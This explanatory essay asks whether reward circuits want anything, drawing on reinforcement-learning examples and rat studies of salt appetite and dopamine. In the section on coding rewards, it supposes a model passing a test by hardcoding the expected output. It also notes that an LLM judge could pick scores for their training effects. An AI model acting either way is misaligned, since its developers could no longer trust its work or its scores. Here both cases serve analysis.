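# Whether reward circuits have goals or are only input-output mechanisms

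## Reward, reward circuits and what it would mean for them to want something

A reward circuit is the physical mechanism, in a brain or a machine, that computes reward signals and sends them to a system that learns. In a rat, it consists of nerve cells, many of them in the brainstem and hypothalamus, and its signal is a change in the firing of other cells. In AI training, the circuit may be a short program whose signal is a number. In both cases, the signal makes behaviour that led to high reward more common and behaviour that led to low reward rarer.

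Neuroscientists and engineers often talk about these mechanisms as if they had aims, saying that the brainstem "wants" the animal to eat or that the reward function "wants" the model to pass its tests. This usually misleads nobody, but such a sentence could describe either of two different kinds of system. An input-output mechanism can be described fully by listing which outputs follow which inputs, and it does not adjust its outputs to reach any outcome. A goal-directed system produces its outputs because of the outcome they lead to, and changes them when they no longer lead there. A smoke alarm is an input-output mechanism, while a person looking for the fire exit is goal-directed and will turn round if smoke fills the corridor.

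### A corridor with food at one end

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates it with a toy world of three squares in a row. We can picture it as a corridor with a rat in it, with food beyond square 3 and a door beyond square 1. If the rat goes through the door, the run ends and it gets nothing.

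The rat's position is the *state*, and its *actions* are a step left and a step right. The *reward* is 1 for reaching the food and 0 for every other step, and the *reward function* is the rule that assigns these numbers. A *policy* is the rat's way of choosing an action in each state, such as "always step right". The *value* of a state is the total reward to expect from there onward under a given policy, with later reward counting for less. Each further step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor, γ (gamma). If γ = 0.9 and the rat always steps right, square 3 has a value of 1, square 2 a value of 0.9, and square 1 a value of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

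The choice of γ affects what the rat has reason to do. At γ = 0, only the reward from the very next step counts, so squares 1 and 2 are worth nothing and the rat has no reason to set out. At γ = 1, a delayed reward is worth as much as an immediate one, so a rat on square 2 has no reason to go right now rather than wander left first and go right later. Murphy leaves the choice of both γ and the reward function to the designer.

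A learner has to find these values by experience. It starts with a guess, say zero everywhere, and after each step corrects the guess by the *reward prediction error*:

r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward received, V(s′) is the current estimate for the new state, and V(s) is the estimate for the state the learner just left. The error is what the learner got, plus what it now expects, minus what it expected before. The learner adds some fraction of the error to V(s). For simplicity, this example assumes that it adds the whole error and that the rat walks straight to the food dish on every run. Before the fifth run, someone empties the dish.

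| Run | Error, square 1 to 2 | Error, square 2 to 3 | Error, square 3 to dish | Values afterwards (squares 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0, 0.9, 1 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0.81, 0.9, 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.81, 0.9, 1 |
| 5 (no food) | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.81, 0.9, 0 |

The reward for reaching the food is the same on run 4 as on run 1, but the error has fallen from 1 to 0 because the food is now expected. Reward and reward prediction error are different quantities, and the error drives learning. This complicates any talk of "the reward signal" in a brain. As an essay in the magazine Asterisk notes, the responses of some dopamine neurons closely parallel prediction errors, so the activity that alters later behaviour already looks like the result of subtracting expected reward from actual reward.

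The rat finds the dish empty on run 5, but it will still set out again on run 6, because only the value of square 3 has changed. The table contains just three numbers, and none of them stands for food. The values of the other two squares will fall only after the rat does more walking.

The same vocabulary applies to language models. The state is the prompt plus the text the model has written so far, an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the policy is the model itself. In the basic set-up Murphy describes, the reward is zero for every token except the last, where the reward is a score for the whole answer.

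The vocabulary doesn't settle whether the reward function belongs to the agent or the environment. In Murphy's diagram, the agent computes its own rewards by comparing its situation with an internal goal, but in his pseudocode, the environment returns the reward in the same line as the next state. The algebra works either way, but readers who start from the diagram will think of reward as the learner's own goal, while those who start from the pseudocode will think of it as something that happens to the learner. Much of the disagreement about what reward "wants" starts with this difference.

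### Six subjects for one sentence

When someone says that reward wants something, the word "reward" may stand for any of six things.

| Subject | In a hungry rat | In training a model to write code |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | A burst or dip in the firing of dopamine neurons | The number 1 or 0 |
| Reward function | The rule that links tastes and bodily states to signals | "1 if every test passes, otherwise 0" |
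| Reward circuit | The cells that carry out the rule | The program that runs the tests, and the computer under it |
| Learning algorithm | The process that changes connections between neurons | The procedure that adjusts the model's weights |
| Learner | The rat, or the parts of its brain that learn | The model |
| Builder | Evolution, by analogy | The engineers |

Take the sentence "reward wants the rat to eat" and try each subject in turn.

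If "reward" means the signal, the sentence is false and hardly makes sense, because a burst of firing lasts only a moment. Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of "7" gets its meaning only from the preferences between ways of behaving that a whole set of rewards expresses. The corridor example supports this, since doubling the reward for food doubles every value in the table but doesn't change the best route.

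A reward function is a rule, and rules don't want things either, but they can rank them. This one gives eating a higher number than not eating, so the weaker claim that it "favours" eating is true. Researchers routinely make stronger claims. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes reward functions that "encode" terminal goals, which are worth reaching for their own sake, and others that also encode instrumental goals, which are only steps towards other goals. Whether "encode" means anything more than "rank" here is part of the dispute.

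To say that the circuit wants the rat to eat is to make a factual claim that its cells adjust their output to get the rat eating. An experimenter could test this by breaking the connection between the circuit's signal and eating, then checking whether the circuit's output changes in a way that restores eating.

The learning algorithm is the easy case because its formula, r + γV(s′) − V(s), has no term for food. If the reward function rewarded a rat for staying away from its food dish, the same formula would train the rat to go hungry.

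The rat does want to eat, in the everyday sense in which hungry animals want food, which is probably why the original sentence sounds right. But then the sentence should be "the rat wants to eat", which doesn't mention reward. Wanting to eat also doesn't imply wanting the reward signal, which the rat may have no way of representing.

An engineer who writes a reward function for a robot wants the robot to do something, but evolution, which built animals' reward circuits, has no purposes. It therefore can't be the agent whose wish a circuit carries out. Hamidi and Deacon (2025) point out in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* that the engineer supplies the reward function in artificial intelligence, while theorists ultimately trace an animal's motivation to evolution. Even theories that derive reward from the body's need to keep its temperature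 or salt level within bounds rely on evolution to explain those bounds. "Evolution wants the rat to eat" is useful shorthand for the fact that rats which ate left more descendants, but it is false if taken literally.

### What wanting takes, and who disagrees

The answers also depend on what counts as wanting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) presents the action-based theory as the most widely held. In its simplest form, to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. This definition is too broad, because a woman with a stutter would count as desiring to stutter. Under the usual revision, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one *believes* are likely to bring it about. This is a much stricter requirement, because many mechanisms tend to produce some result but far fewer have beliefs about how to produce it.

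Abel and Ho set a similar standard for goals. They say a goal combines with new knowledge to change behaviour. If experimenters move the water in a maze and a rat soon stops going to the old spot, Abel and Ho take this as evidence that the rat had a goal, because a rat with only a habit would keep going there. The corridor learner sets out for a dish it has just found empty, which looks more like habit.

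It is also difficult to get evidence about whether a system has goals. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) divides current work on goals in AI systems into two approaches. Some researchers attribute goals to a system based on its behaviour, wherever this helps predict what the system will do. Others look inside the model for a state that corresponds to the goal. The paper finds technical and conceptual problems in both approaches, and finds that both assume researchers can list the possible goals and specify them well enough to look for them.

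Two writers on AI safety have argued that people see goals in reward where there are none. Steven Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem, which learns from scratch, and a mostly innate Steering Subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem and supplies the reward. He describes the Steering Subsystem as a "relatively simple, hardcoded input-output machine" that doesn't understand the world and has no explicit goals for the future. Alex Turner, writing about artificial systems, argues that a reward function doesn't represent a goal and that reward is better understood as what reshapes the learner.

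The textbook tradition in reinforcement learning takes the other side. Murphy defines the agent's goal as choosing a policy that maximises expected total reward, and the computer scientist Richard Sutton has proposed that everything we mean by goals can be put in this form. The philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder connect reward with wanting even more closely, identifying desires with states of the brain's reward system. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) sets out and amends their view.

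These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they are about different things. Byrnes is describing a circuit, while Turner is describing reward functions and what trained learners end up caring about. The textbooks define a learner's goal with a reward function, which is partly a choice about how to set up a problem. For Arpaly and Schroeder, the whole organism has the desire. Even if a rat's desire for food is a state of its reward system, it is the rat that wants food, much as a person digests lunch although digestion happens in the stomach. A philosopher could therefore accept their theory and also agree with everything Byrnes says about the brainstem.

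The Asterisk essay shows how easily one subject can be confused with another. It praises Byrnes's model and describes the Steering Subsystem as the part that "sets the goals, priorities, and reward signals" for learning. That is compatible with the Steering Subsystem having no goals of its own, just as a dial can set an oven's temperature without having a goal. But the essay also says that evolution built "a teacher inside the same brain", which suggests that the subsystem does have goals, since teachers usually want their pupils to learn something.

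Turner and the textbooks still disagree about whether a reward function represents a goal, unless they mean different things by "goal". Whether a particular circuit adjusts its output to reach an outcome depends on the circuit, so no definition will settle it.

### Four cases

A thermostat turns on the heat when the temperature falls below the set point. It isn't a reward circuit, because it trains nothing, but it is the simplest device that people are tempted to credit with a goal. Experts disagree about whether it is even an agent. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) cites it as a standard example of a "simple reflex agent", the lowest grade of agent in a common classification from artificial intelligence. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) denies that it is an agent at all. The paper grants that the thermostat senses the effects of its own switching, but says that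 it only compares the temperature with the set point and cannot revise anything.

**The rat's salt-appetite circuit.** A rat that runs short of sodium seeks out salt. Part of the mechanism is a small group of brainstem cells called HSD2 neurons. They are named after an enzyme that lets them respond to aldosterone, a hormone that drives salt intake. *Neurobehavioral Mechanisms of Sodium Appetite* reviews experiments in which Joel Geerling and colleagues put rats on a sodium-deficient diet and looked for a chemical marker of recent activity in these cells. After six days, about 35% of the cells showed the marker. It returned to normal within two hours of the rats getting salt solution to drink.

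The dopamine response changes too. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that in rats with normal sodium levels, a taste of salt solution lowered the activity of midbrain dopamine neurons below baseline, and the rats licked less. After sodium depletion, the same solution triggered vigorous licking and larger peaks of dopamine activity than sugar had. So the same taste can act as a punishment or a reward, depending on the state of the body.

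*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* explains that laboratory rats have almost never been short of sodium, so experimenters can put them into a state that is new to them by depriving them of it. A cue that a rat had linked with an unpleasantly salty taste then attracts the rat instead of repelling it. It looks very much as if something in the rat's brain represents the body's need for salt. A fixed rule with two inputs, taste and sodium level, would also reverse the response to the taste itself, but the reversed response to the cue is harder to explain because the rat learned the cue's link with salt.

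The HSD2 neurons are only part of the salt-appetite circuit. *Aldosterone-induced salt appetite requires HSD2 neurons* claims that the cells are necessary when aldosterone causes the appetite, but aldosterone is only one route to it. According to *Brain sodium sensing for regulation of thirst, salt appetite, and blood pressure*, silencing these cells doesn't abolish salt appetite completely, and activating them alone doesn't produce it. They work together with a second hormone, angiotensin II, and with regions of the forebrain, and the circuit includes all of these.

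Murphy explains that for coding problems, engineers can use a test script that runs a set of unit tests (small automatic checks on a program's output) and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass. Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts lists, and the only test feeds in 3, 1, 2 and expects 1, 2, 3. A model gets 1 whether it writes a proper sorting function or just "if the input is 3, 1, 2, return 1, 2, 3". The engineers wanted a function that sorts lists, but it is hard to see how the script could want that, if it wants anything, since it responds to both programs in the same way.

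**A language model acting as judge.** Tests can't grade a poem or a summary, so developers often use a second language model to do it. They write a prompt describing what the judge should look for. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has called such a prompt a "constitution". The judge may score an answer directly, or it may compare two answers, and developers then use its preferences to train a separate reward model. Some judges also write out their reasoning. Murphy imagines one writing that a response is helpful but gets a fact wrong, and so deserves a score of 0.3.

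The judge has the same role in training as the script, but it is also a learner shaped by earlier training. It acts as a reward circuit for the model it grades, yet it can represent what its score will be used for and could in principle give a score because of the effects that score would have. The script can do neither, because it is a program that compares two lists.

### The questions to put to each case

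Six questions, taken in order, do most of the work of deciding whether "wants" is the right word.

1. What does the mechanism take in, and what does it send out?
2. If its outputs stopped leading to the supposed goal, would it change them?
3. What is it for, given the history that put it there?
4. What does its signal mean? Does it describe how things are, as a belief does, or direct how they are to be, as a command does?
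5. Does the reward function state a goal, or does it only hand out numbers?
6. Has the learner taken over a goal from its training, and if so, is that goal reward itself or something that came along with reward?

Asking the questions in this order helps avoid the common mistake of treating an answer to the third as an answer to the second. If a circuit exists because it made animals eat, that answers the third question, but it doesn't show that the circuit is trying to make them eat, which would answer the second. A heart is for pumping blood, but it wouldn't look for another way to move the blood if pumping stopped working. The sixth question is about the learner, so it doesn't apply to the thermostat, which trains nothing. For the judge, it applies both to the model it grades and to the judge itself.

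## Trace what the brain's reward circuits take in and send out

People who say that "the brainstem" rewards an animal for eating usually mean a group of structures, some of which lie outside it. The brainstem is the stalk that joins the spinal cord to the rest of the brain. From bottom to top, it consists of the medulla, the pons and the midbrain. The hypothalamus, which contains many of the cells that sense bodily need, sits just above the brainstem and is part of the forebrain. The forebrain also includes the cortex and the striatum, a large structure beneath the cortex that helps to select actions.

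| Part | In the brainstem? | Main inputs | Main outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need-sensing cells of the hypothalamus | No | Hormones, nutrients and salts in the blood | Other forebrain areas, dopamine neurons, brainstem areas that control eating |
| Nucleus of the solitary tract | Yes, in the medulla | Taste, signals from the gut, hormones | Mouth movements, the parabrachial nucleus, the hypothalamus |
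| Parabrachial nucleus | Yes, in the pons | Taste, pain, signals from the gut | The hypothalamus, thalamus and amygdala |
| Dopamine neurons of the ventral tegmental area | Yes, in the midbrain | Signals from the hypothalamus, the striatum and much of the brainstem | Dopamine, mostly to the striatum and prefrontal cortex |
| Striatum | No | Signals from the cortex, dopamine | Circuits that release or hold back actions |

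Taste nerves from the tongue end in the nucleus of the solitary tract. Researchers most often describe its front part as a "taste relay" (Pilato, O'Connell and colleagues, 2024, *Electrophysiological responses to appetitive and consummatory behavior*). The HSD2 neurons, which respond to the salt-appetite hormone aldosterone, lie in the same nucleus, so signals about salt on the tongue and the body's need for salt arrive in one small structure. Pain signals take a partly separate route, along fibres from the spinal cord to the parabrachial nucleus, which connects to the hypothalamus and to the amygdala, a forebrain structure involved in fear.

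### How the circuits sense need

The brainstem helps sense hunger, though for decades most researchers thought that only the hypothalamus did. *The Neuroanatomical Axis for Control of Energy Balance* (Grill and Kaplan, 2002) reviews the experiments that undermined the older view. Some of them used drugs that stop cells from using glucose, which make a rat eat as if its blood sugar were low. Injecting such a drug into the fluid-filled spaces of the forebrain made rats eat. When R. Ritter and colleagues plugged the narrow channel that carries this fluid down to the brainstem, the injection no longer worked, which showed that the drug had been acting on the brainstem.

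Leptin, a hormone that fat tissue releases, acts in both the brainstem and the forebrain. When Grill and his colleagues injected it into the fluid beside the brainstem, rats ate less for up to 24 hours. Each dose had an effect indistinguishable from that of the same dose in the forebrain.

The hypothalamus does have its own hunger cells. The best known are the AgRP neurons, named after a protein they release, which become active when an animal goes without food. In 2015, J. Nicholas Betley and colleagues reported that mice learned to avoid flavours and places paired with switching these cells on, and to prefer those paired with switching them off. In hungry mice, the cells' activity fell rapidly at the mere sign of food. Mice also learned avoidance when the researchers activated a separate group of cells that promote thirst. Betley and colleagues concluded that the cells send an unpleasant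 teaching signal, and that animals learn to prefer whatever comes before it stops.

So the output of a need-sensing cell doesn't depend only on the state of the body. If it did, AgRP neurons would stay active until nutrients reached the blood. Salt appetite is similar. *Neurobehavioral Mechanisms of Sodium Appetite* describes an experiment in which Wolf, Schulkin and Simson gave sodium-depleted rats enough salt solution to cover their deficit, either by mouth or straight into the stomach. When the rats could later drink as much salt solution as they liked, those that had tasted their dose drank about 2 mL, however long the delay. Those that had received it in the stomach drank about 3 mL at delays of up to four hours, and rats that had received none drank 5 mL. The untasted salt satisfied the rats nearly as well as the tasted salt only after 16 hours. This circuit's inputs must therefore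 include the salt that has passed over the tongue as well as the sodium in the body.

### Rats without a forebrain

Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren tested what the lower brainstem can do alone. They cut through the top of the midbrain in rats, disconnecting everything below from the forebrain. Any dopamine neurons below the cut could no longer send signals to the striatum. These "decerebrate" rats didn't eat or drink on their own, so the researchers couldn't measure their response to a taste by how much they consumed.

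Grill (2014), in *Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren*, recalls how he and Norgren got around this problem. They ran a tube into the front of each rat's mouth, delivered tiny volumes of liquid and studied video of its face frame by frame. Intact rats showed two stereotyped patterns. Sugar produced rhythmic tongue movements and swallowing, while bitter quinine produced movements that drove the liquid out. Decerebrate rats reacted in the same ways, so the lower brainstem is enough to accept one taste and reject another.

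The brainstem alone isn't enough to make a rat go and look for food. In *Neurological tests and behavioral deficits in chronic thalamic and chronic decerebrate rats* (1978), Grill and Norgren compared ten decerebrate rats with twelve intact ones. The decerebrates stayed where they were and did nothing unprompted except groom. But a pinch of the tail or a squirt of water on the fur often set off well-coordinated running, jumping and climbing.

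Ten other rats kept the thalamus, a relay station beneath the cortex, but lost everything above and in front of it. They moved more normally than the decerebrates, but they rejected every taste, including sugar, as if it were quinine. The decerebrates still accepted sugar, even though they had less brain left. Grill takes this as a sign that higher brain structures can influence which of the two reactions a taste produces.

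Hunger also changes the reactions. Grill and Norgren (1978), in *Chronically decerebrate rats demonstrate satiation but not bait shyness*, found that food-deprived decerebrate rats swallowed a taste they had rejected when full. Grill and Norgren also repeatedly gave rats a new taste and then made them ill with lithium chloride. Intact rats learned to reject the taste, but decerebrates kept swallowing it.

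The evidence is less clear on how far the lower brainstem can make up for missed meals. Grill and Kaplan report that, unlike intact rats, decerebrates don't overeat after food deprivation. But in an experiment on thirst, food-deprived decerebrates drank more of a weak sugar solution. In the same experiment, dehydration didn't make decerebrates drink more water, so at least part of the circuit for thirst must lie in the forebrain.

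Salt appetite also needs the forebrain, but not the neocortex, the brain's outer sheet. Grill, Schulkin and Flynn reported in 1986 that decerebrate rats did not drink more salt solution when they were short of sodium. Wolf, Dicara and Braun (1970), in *Sodium appetite in rats after neocortical ablation*, removed the whole neocortex from some rats, and these rats still drank more salt solution after sodium depletion. This leaves the older forebrain structures beneath the neocortex, such as the hypothalamus and amygdala.

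Studying decerebrate rats is the closest researchers have come to watching a brainstem act alone. A decerebrate rat swallows sugar and spits out quinine, but it would starve beside a full dish. Saying that the brainstem "wants" the rat to eat therefore credits the brainstem with something it can't do in isolation. These rats may exaggerate the brainstem's limits, because the surgery also cuts the pathways through which an intact brainstem influences the rest of the brain.

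### A lever that had only ever meant salt

The decerebrates reacted to liquids already in their mouths. An intact rat can also react to a cue that a liquid is coming. For example, a cue for disgusting salt starts to attract a rat the first time the rat is short of sodium.

*Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational 'Wanting'* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) studied this reversal in twelve rats. A metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, and then a tube sent salt water directly into the rat's mouth. The water was 9% salt, about three times as salty as the sea, and rats usually refuse to drink water this salty. A second lever, on the opposite wall and with a different sound, came before sugar water. Nothing followed a third lever. After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and sometimes a rat stayed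 pressed against the far wall.

One night, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the effects of severe sodium shortage. The next day, they presented the levers without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared that day, the rats ran to it and began to sniff and nibble it within seconds. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any previous day, although they had only ever found salt water disgusting. They approached the sugar lever no more than before and still ignored the third one, so the injections hadn't simply made them keener on levers in general.

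In the second half of the test, salt water followed the lever again. The rats showed signs of enjoyment, such as sticking out the tongue and licking the paws, 40 times as often as on any earlier day, and their signs of disgust fell by more than half. The researchers then gave them free access to a milder salt solution for five days. Once their sodium was back to normal, the lever partly repelled them again, even though they hadn't tasted the 9% solution since the test.

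The corridor learner in the previous section could not have done this, because it stored a value for each square and only another visit could change that value. If the rats had learned the same way, the salt lever would have stayed repulsive until they had tasted salt in their new state and found it good.

Older experiments support the same conclusion. Spector (2015), in *George Wolf and Innate Mechanisms of Sodium Appetite*, describes one in which Krieckhaus and Wolf trained thirsty rats to press a lever for water or for one of several salt solutions. They then depleted the rats of sodium and tested them with a lever that no longer delivered anything. Rats whose lever had produced a sodium salt pressed two to three times more than rats whose lever had produced water, potassium chloride or calcium chloride. According to *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, rats will even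 drink a bitter or sour liquid that contains no salt if experimenters previously mixed salt into it.

But rats fail some tests that look very similar. In experiments by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When the rats were thirsty instead of hungry, they favoured the lever only if they had already drunk sugar water while thirsty. Any explanation of the salt-lever result has to account for why these rats needed that experience and the salt-deprived rats didn't need any.

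### Byrnes's explanation

Steven Byrnes offers such an explanation in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024). He has marked his earlier attempt, *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, as out of date. His hypothesis uses his division of the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a mostly innate Steering Subsystem, which he compares to two gears in one machine. It runs as follows:

1. The lever appears, and the rat's cortex produces a thought. From its training, the rat expects salt in its mouth within seconds.
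2. Learned circuits in and around the striatum turn the thought into a scorecard. Byrnes calls these circuits Thought Assessors. One predicts *valence*, which is roughly how good or bad the thought will prove to be. Hundreds of others predict particular bodily events, such as the taste of salt. After 50 bad experiences, the scorecard shows low valence and imminent salt.
3. Innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem combine the scorecard with their own measurements of the body, which now include a shortage of sodium. These circuits have no way of recognising a lever, and they don't need one, because the scorecard has the same format whatever the rat is thinking about.
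4. The innate circuits can defer to the predicted valence or override it. In a rat with normal sodium, nothing overrides the bad prediction. In a depleted rat, an innate rule responds to "salt is coming" plus "sodium is low" with a positive signal.
5. The positive signal keeps the thought going, and the rat acts on it. It also trains the Thought Assessors, so that their next predictions are closer to the signal.

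On this account, the rats learned nothing new overnight. Their scorecard for the lever was the same on both days, but the innate circuits responded to it differently. The Steering Subsystem doesn't have to predict the future itself, since all its information about the future comes from the scorecard.

Byrnes explains the thirsty rats' behavior by the delay between pressing the lever and drinking. The salt lever was out for eight seconds, and the salt arrived as it withdrew. A rat that pressed for sugar water still had to walk to a dispenser, open a flap and start drinking. Byrnes proposes that predictions of bodily events fade over just a few seconds or steps, while predictions of valence extend much further ahead. If so, the rat "knows" that pressing leads to sugar water, but no prediction of a drink reaches the innate circuit that responds to thirst.

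One of Balleine's experiments supports this. Rats that had learned to press a lever for food while hungry kept pressing it when they were full, but they rarely opened the flap to get the food. Being full affected only the step just before eating. The smell of food at the flap could have caused this, but when Balleine and colleagues studied timing more systematically in 1995, they again found that rats depended more on experience when consequences were distant than when they were almost immediate.

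Dickinson noticed something similar on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon, then drank too much wine and was sick. The next morning he was thirsty and cheerfully set out to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he was close enough to see it.

Byrnes presents all this as a hypothesis, and parts of it are open to challenge, including his claim that innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem make the final judgement. Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, agrees that genes specify the basic rewards and suggests there may be about 100 of them. But he holds that in primates, including humans, the orbitofrontal cortex computes how much a reward is worth. The rats without a neocortex show that a rat doesn't need the orbitofrontal cortex when there is salt to taste, but nobody tested whether those rats would respond to a cue for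 salt.

Experience could also change the salt circuit, even if the circuit is innate. *Salt Appetite Is Reduced by a Single Experience of Drinking Hypertonic Saline* (Greenwood et al., 2014) found that a single day of drinking strong salt water changed rats' later preference for salt. The change may lie in what the rats had learned about salt, which would leave Byrnes's division intact, or in the Steering Subsystem, in which case "hardcoded" is too strong a word for that subsystem.

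### A rival explanation

Robinson and Berridge explain their result with *incentive salience*, the pull that makes an animal approach a reward or its cue. The idea has roots in the 1980s, when, according to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Frederick Toates suggested that the pull of a learned cue depends on the animal's current internal state. A cue for food would attract a hungry animal but not a full one.

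In the mathematical version, the brain adjusts a cue's learned value by a factor κ (kappa) that reflects its current state. Leaving aside later rewards, the pull of the cue is

r + log κ

where r is the value the animal has learned. Suppose the salt lever has a learned value of −2. In the state in which the rat was trained, κ is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the pull is −2. If sodium depletion raises κ to 20, its logarithm is about 3, and the pull becomes +1. The rat approaches the lever although r hasn't changed.

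The equation reproduces the reversal, but κ has to depend on what the cue predicts. If κ applied to every cue, it would also add 3 to the pull of the sugar lever, and the rats showed no extra interest in that lever. Robinson and Berridge accept this and argue that the rat uses a memory of how the salt tasted, separate from any memory of how bad it was. *Where does value come from?*, by Juechems and Summerfield, makes the related criticism that the theory doesn't specify how the brain represents the body's state or how an animal chooses which appetite to satisfy.

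In both explanations, the rat remembers that the lever signals a salty taste, and its current need for sodium gives that taste a new value without further learning. But Byrnes places this process in the hypothalamus and brainstem, while Robinson and Berridge place it in a circuit that runs from the midbrain dopamine neurons to the striatum and prefrontal cortex.

To see which regions were involved, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that marks recently active cells, in a separate group of rats. In depleted rats that saw the salt lever, Fos was 1,700% higher than normal in one part of the nucleus accumbens, a region of the striatum, and over 450% higher in the ventral tegmental area. Depletion without the lever produced smaller increases in fewer places. This shows that need and cue together activated the circuit, but not that the judgement took place there. An innate signal from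 the hypothalamus could have produced the same activity in these regions.

### Reward as a fall in need

Byrnes's rule for salt distinguishes only between enough sodium and too little. Real needs vary in degree and compete with each other, so a fuller account has to include how much reward each outcome produces. Juechems and Summerfield point out that the environment doesn't supply these values. When an animal eats an apple, it senses the taste, and its brain has to work out how rewarding that taste is.

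Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, propose a rule. They describe the body as a list of levels, such as glucose and temperature, each with a set point. *Drive* is the body's distance from its set points, and reward is the amount by which an outcome reduces it:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

H is the current state of the body, K is the change the outcome makes to it, and D is the drive. The theory doesn't specify how steeply drive rises with distance from the set point. In a simple example, a single level has a set point of 100, drive is the square of the distance from it, and a meal raises the level by 10.

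| Level before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 400 | 100 | +300 |
| 90 | 100 | 0 | +100 |
| 95 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | −100 |

The same meal is rewarding to a hungry animal and punishing to a full one. Because drive is the squared distance from the set point, the first meal is more rewarding than the second. If drive were the plain distance, the reward would be +10 at both 80 and 90.

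Keramati and Gutkin prove that with this definition, an animal that maximises its reward also keeps its body as close as possible to the set points, if it discounts later rewards. Two routes from 80 to 100 show why discounting matters. On the direct route, the animal eats two meals and gets rewards of 300 and then 100. On the detour, it first lets its level sink to 60, for a reward of −1,200, and then eats enough to reach 100, for a reward of 1,600. Both routes total 400, so without discounting the animal has no reason to avoid the detour, even if a level of 60 might kill it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the direct route is worth 300 + 90 = 390 and the detour only −1,200 + 1,440 = 240.

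The theory also covers learning to act before a need arises. Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments in which rats received a daily injection of alcohol after a distinctive cue. Alcohol lowers body temperature. The drop was large on the first day but gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day, the rats got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. They had learned to warm up in advance. In the researchers' simulation, a learner develops the same response because warming up keeps its temperature closer to the set point, which reduces its punishment.

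*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the theory to salt. Its simulated rats become more likely to drink sodium chloride when they are short of sodium. Drinking potassium chloride uses energy without relieving the shortage, so it produces a negative prediction error. According to the paper, this fits recordings from real rats, in which potassium chloride produced no dopamine response.

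An animal with food in its mouth can't yet measure what the food will do to its body. Keramati and Gutkin therefore assume that it estimates this effect, K, from the taste. That would explain why salt by mouth satisfied rats sooner than salt in the stomach. It would also explain some overeating, if very tasty food leads the brain to overestimate how much the food will reduce the body's need.

The equation makes salt rewarding as soon as a depleted rat tastes it, but the lever would keep its old negative value until the rat learned otherwise, so the equation alone can't explain why the rats went to the salt lever. To get the instant reversal, the brain would have to apply the equation to the taste it predicts, much as in steps 2 to 4 of Byrnes's hypothesis. A set point in an equation also doesn't show that any cell contains one. Several circuits that pull in opposite directions could hold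 a level steady without anything in them representing the value 100.

### What dopamine neurons send

All these accounts require a signal that changes later behaviour, and the leading candidate is dopamine. Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued for this in 1997 using recordings from monkeys. At first, the monkeys' dopamine neurons fired when juice arrived unexpectedly. After a cue had repeatedly preceded the juice, the neurons fired at the cue and no longer responded to the juice. When the expected juice did not arrive, firing dipped at the moment it was due. The burst, the lack of response and the dip match the reward prediction errors of 1, 0 and −1 at the corridor rat's dish.

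The body's needs affect this signal too. The hypothalamus sends fibres to the dopamine neurons, and the reversal in their response to salt reported in *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* shows the effect. In that experiment, six rats heard the same five-second tone before every drink, three-quarters of which were sugar and one-quarter salt. The rats couldn't tell from the tone which drink was coming, so the difference in response had to arise when they tasted it.

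Few researchers doubt that many dopamine neurons behave like this, but some dispute, on several grounds, whether the signal is about reward value at all.

Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, reviewed the literature and ran new tests on dopamine-depleted animals. They argued that dopamine produces neither the pleasure of a reward nor learning about it, and proposed that it supplies incentive salience. The salt lever later provided an example, because the cue's pull changed without any new outcome that could produce a prediction error. This is strong evidence against the view that a cue's pull is just its stored value, but weaker evidence against prediction errors, which could still train the stored value that the body's state then adjusts.

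Other researchers accept that dopamine drives learning but deny that the learning has to concern reward. In 2017, Melissa Sharpe and colleagues presented rats with sequences of neutral cues, without food. The later cue was already predictable, which normally prevents rats from linking a newly added cue to it. When the researchers briefly activated dopamine neurons as the later cue began, the rats formed the link anyway. After the researchers paired the later cue with food, the rats looked for food when they heard the added cue, even though food had never directly followed it. Dopamine had helped them learn that one neutral cue follows another. On this view, dopamine neurons signal *sensory* prediction errors, which arise when any event differs from what the animal expected, even if it is no better or worse.

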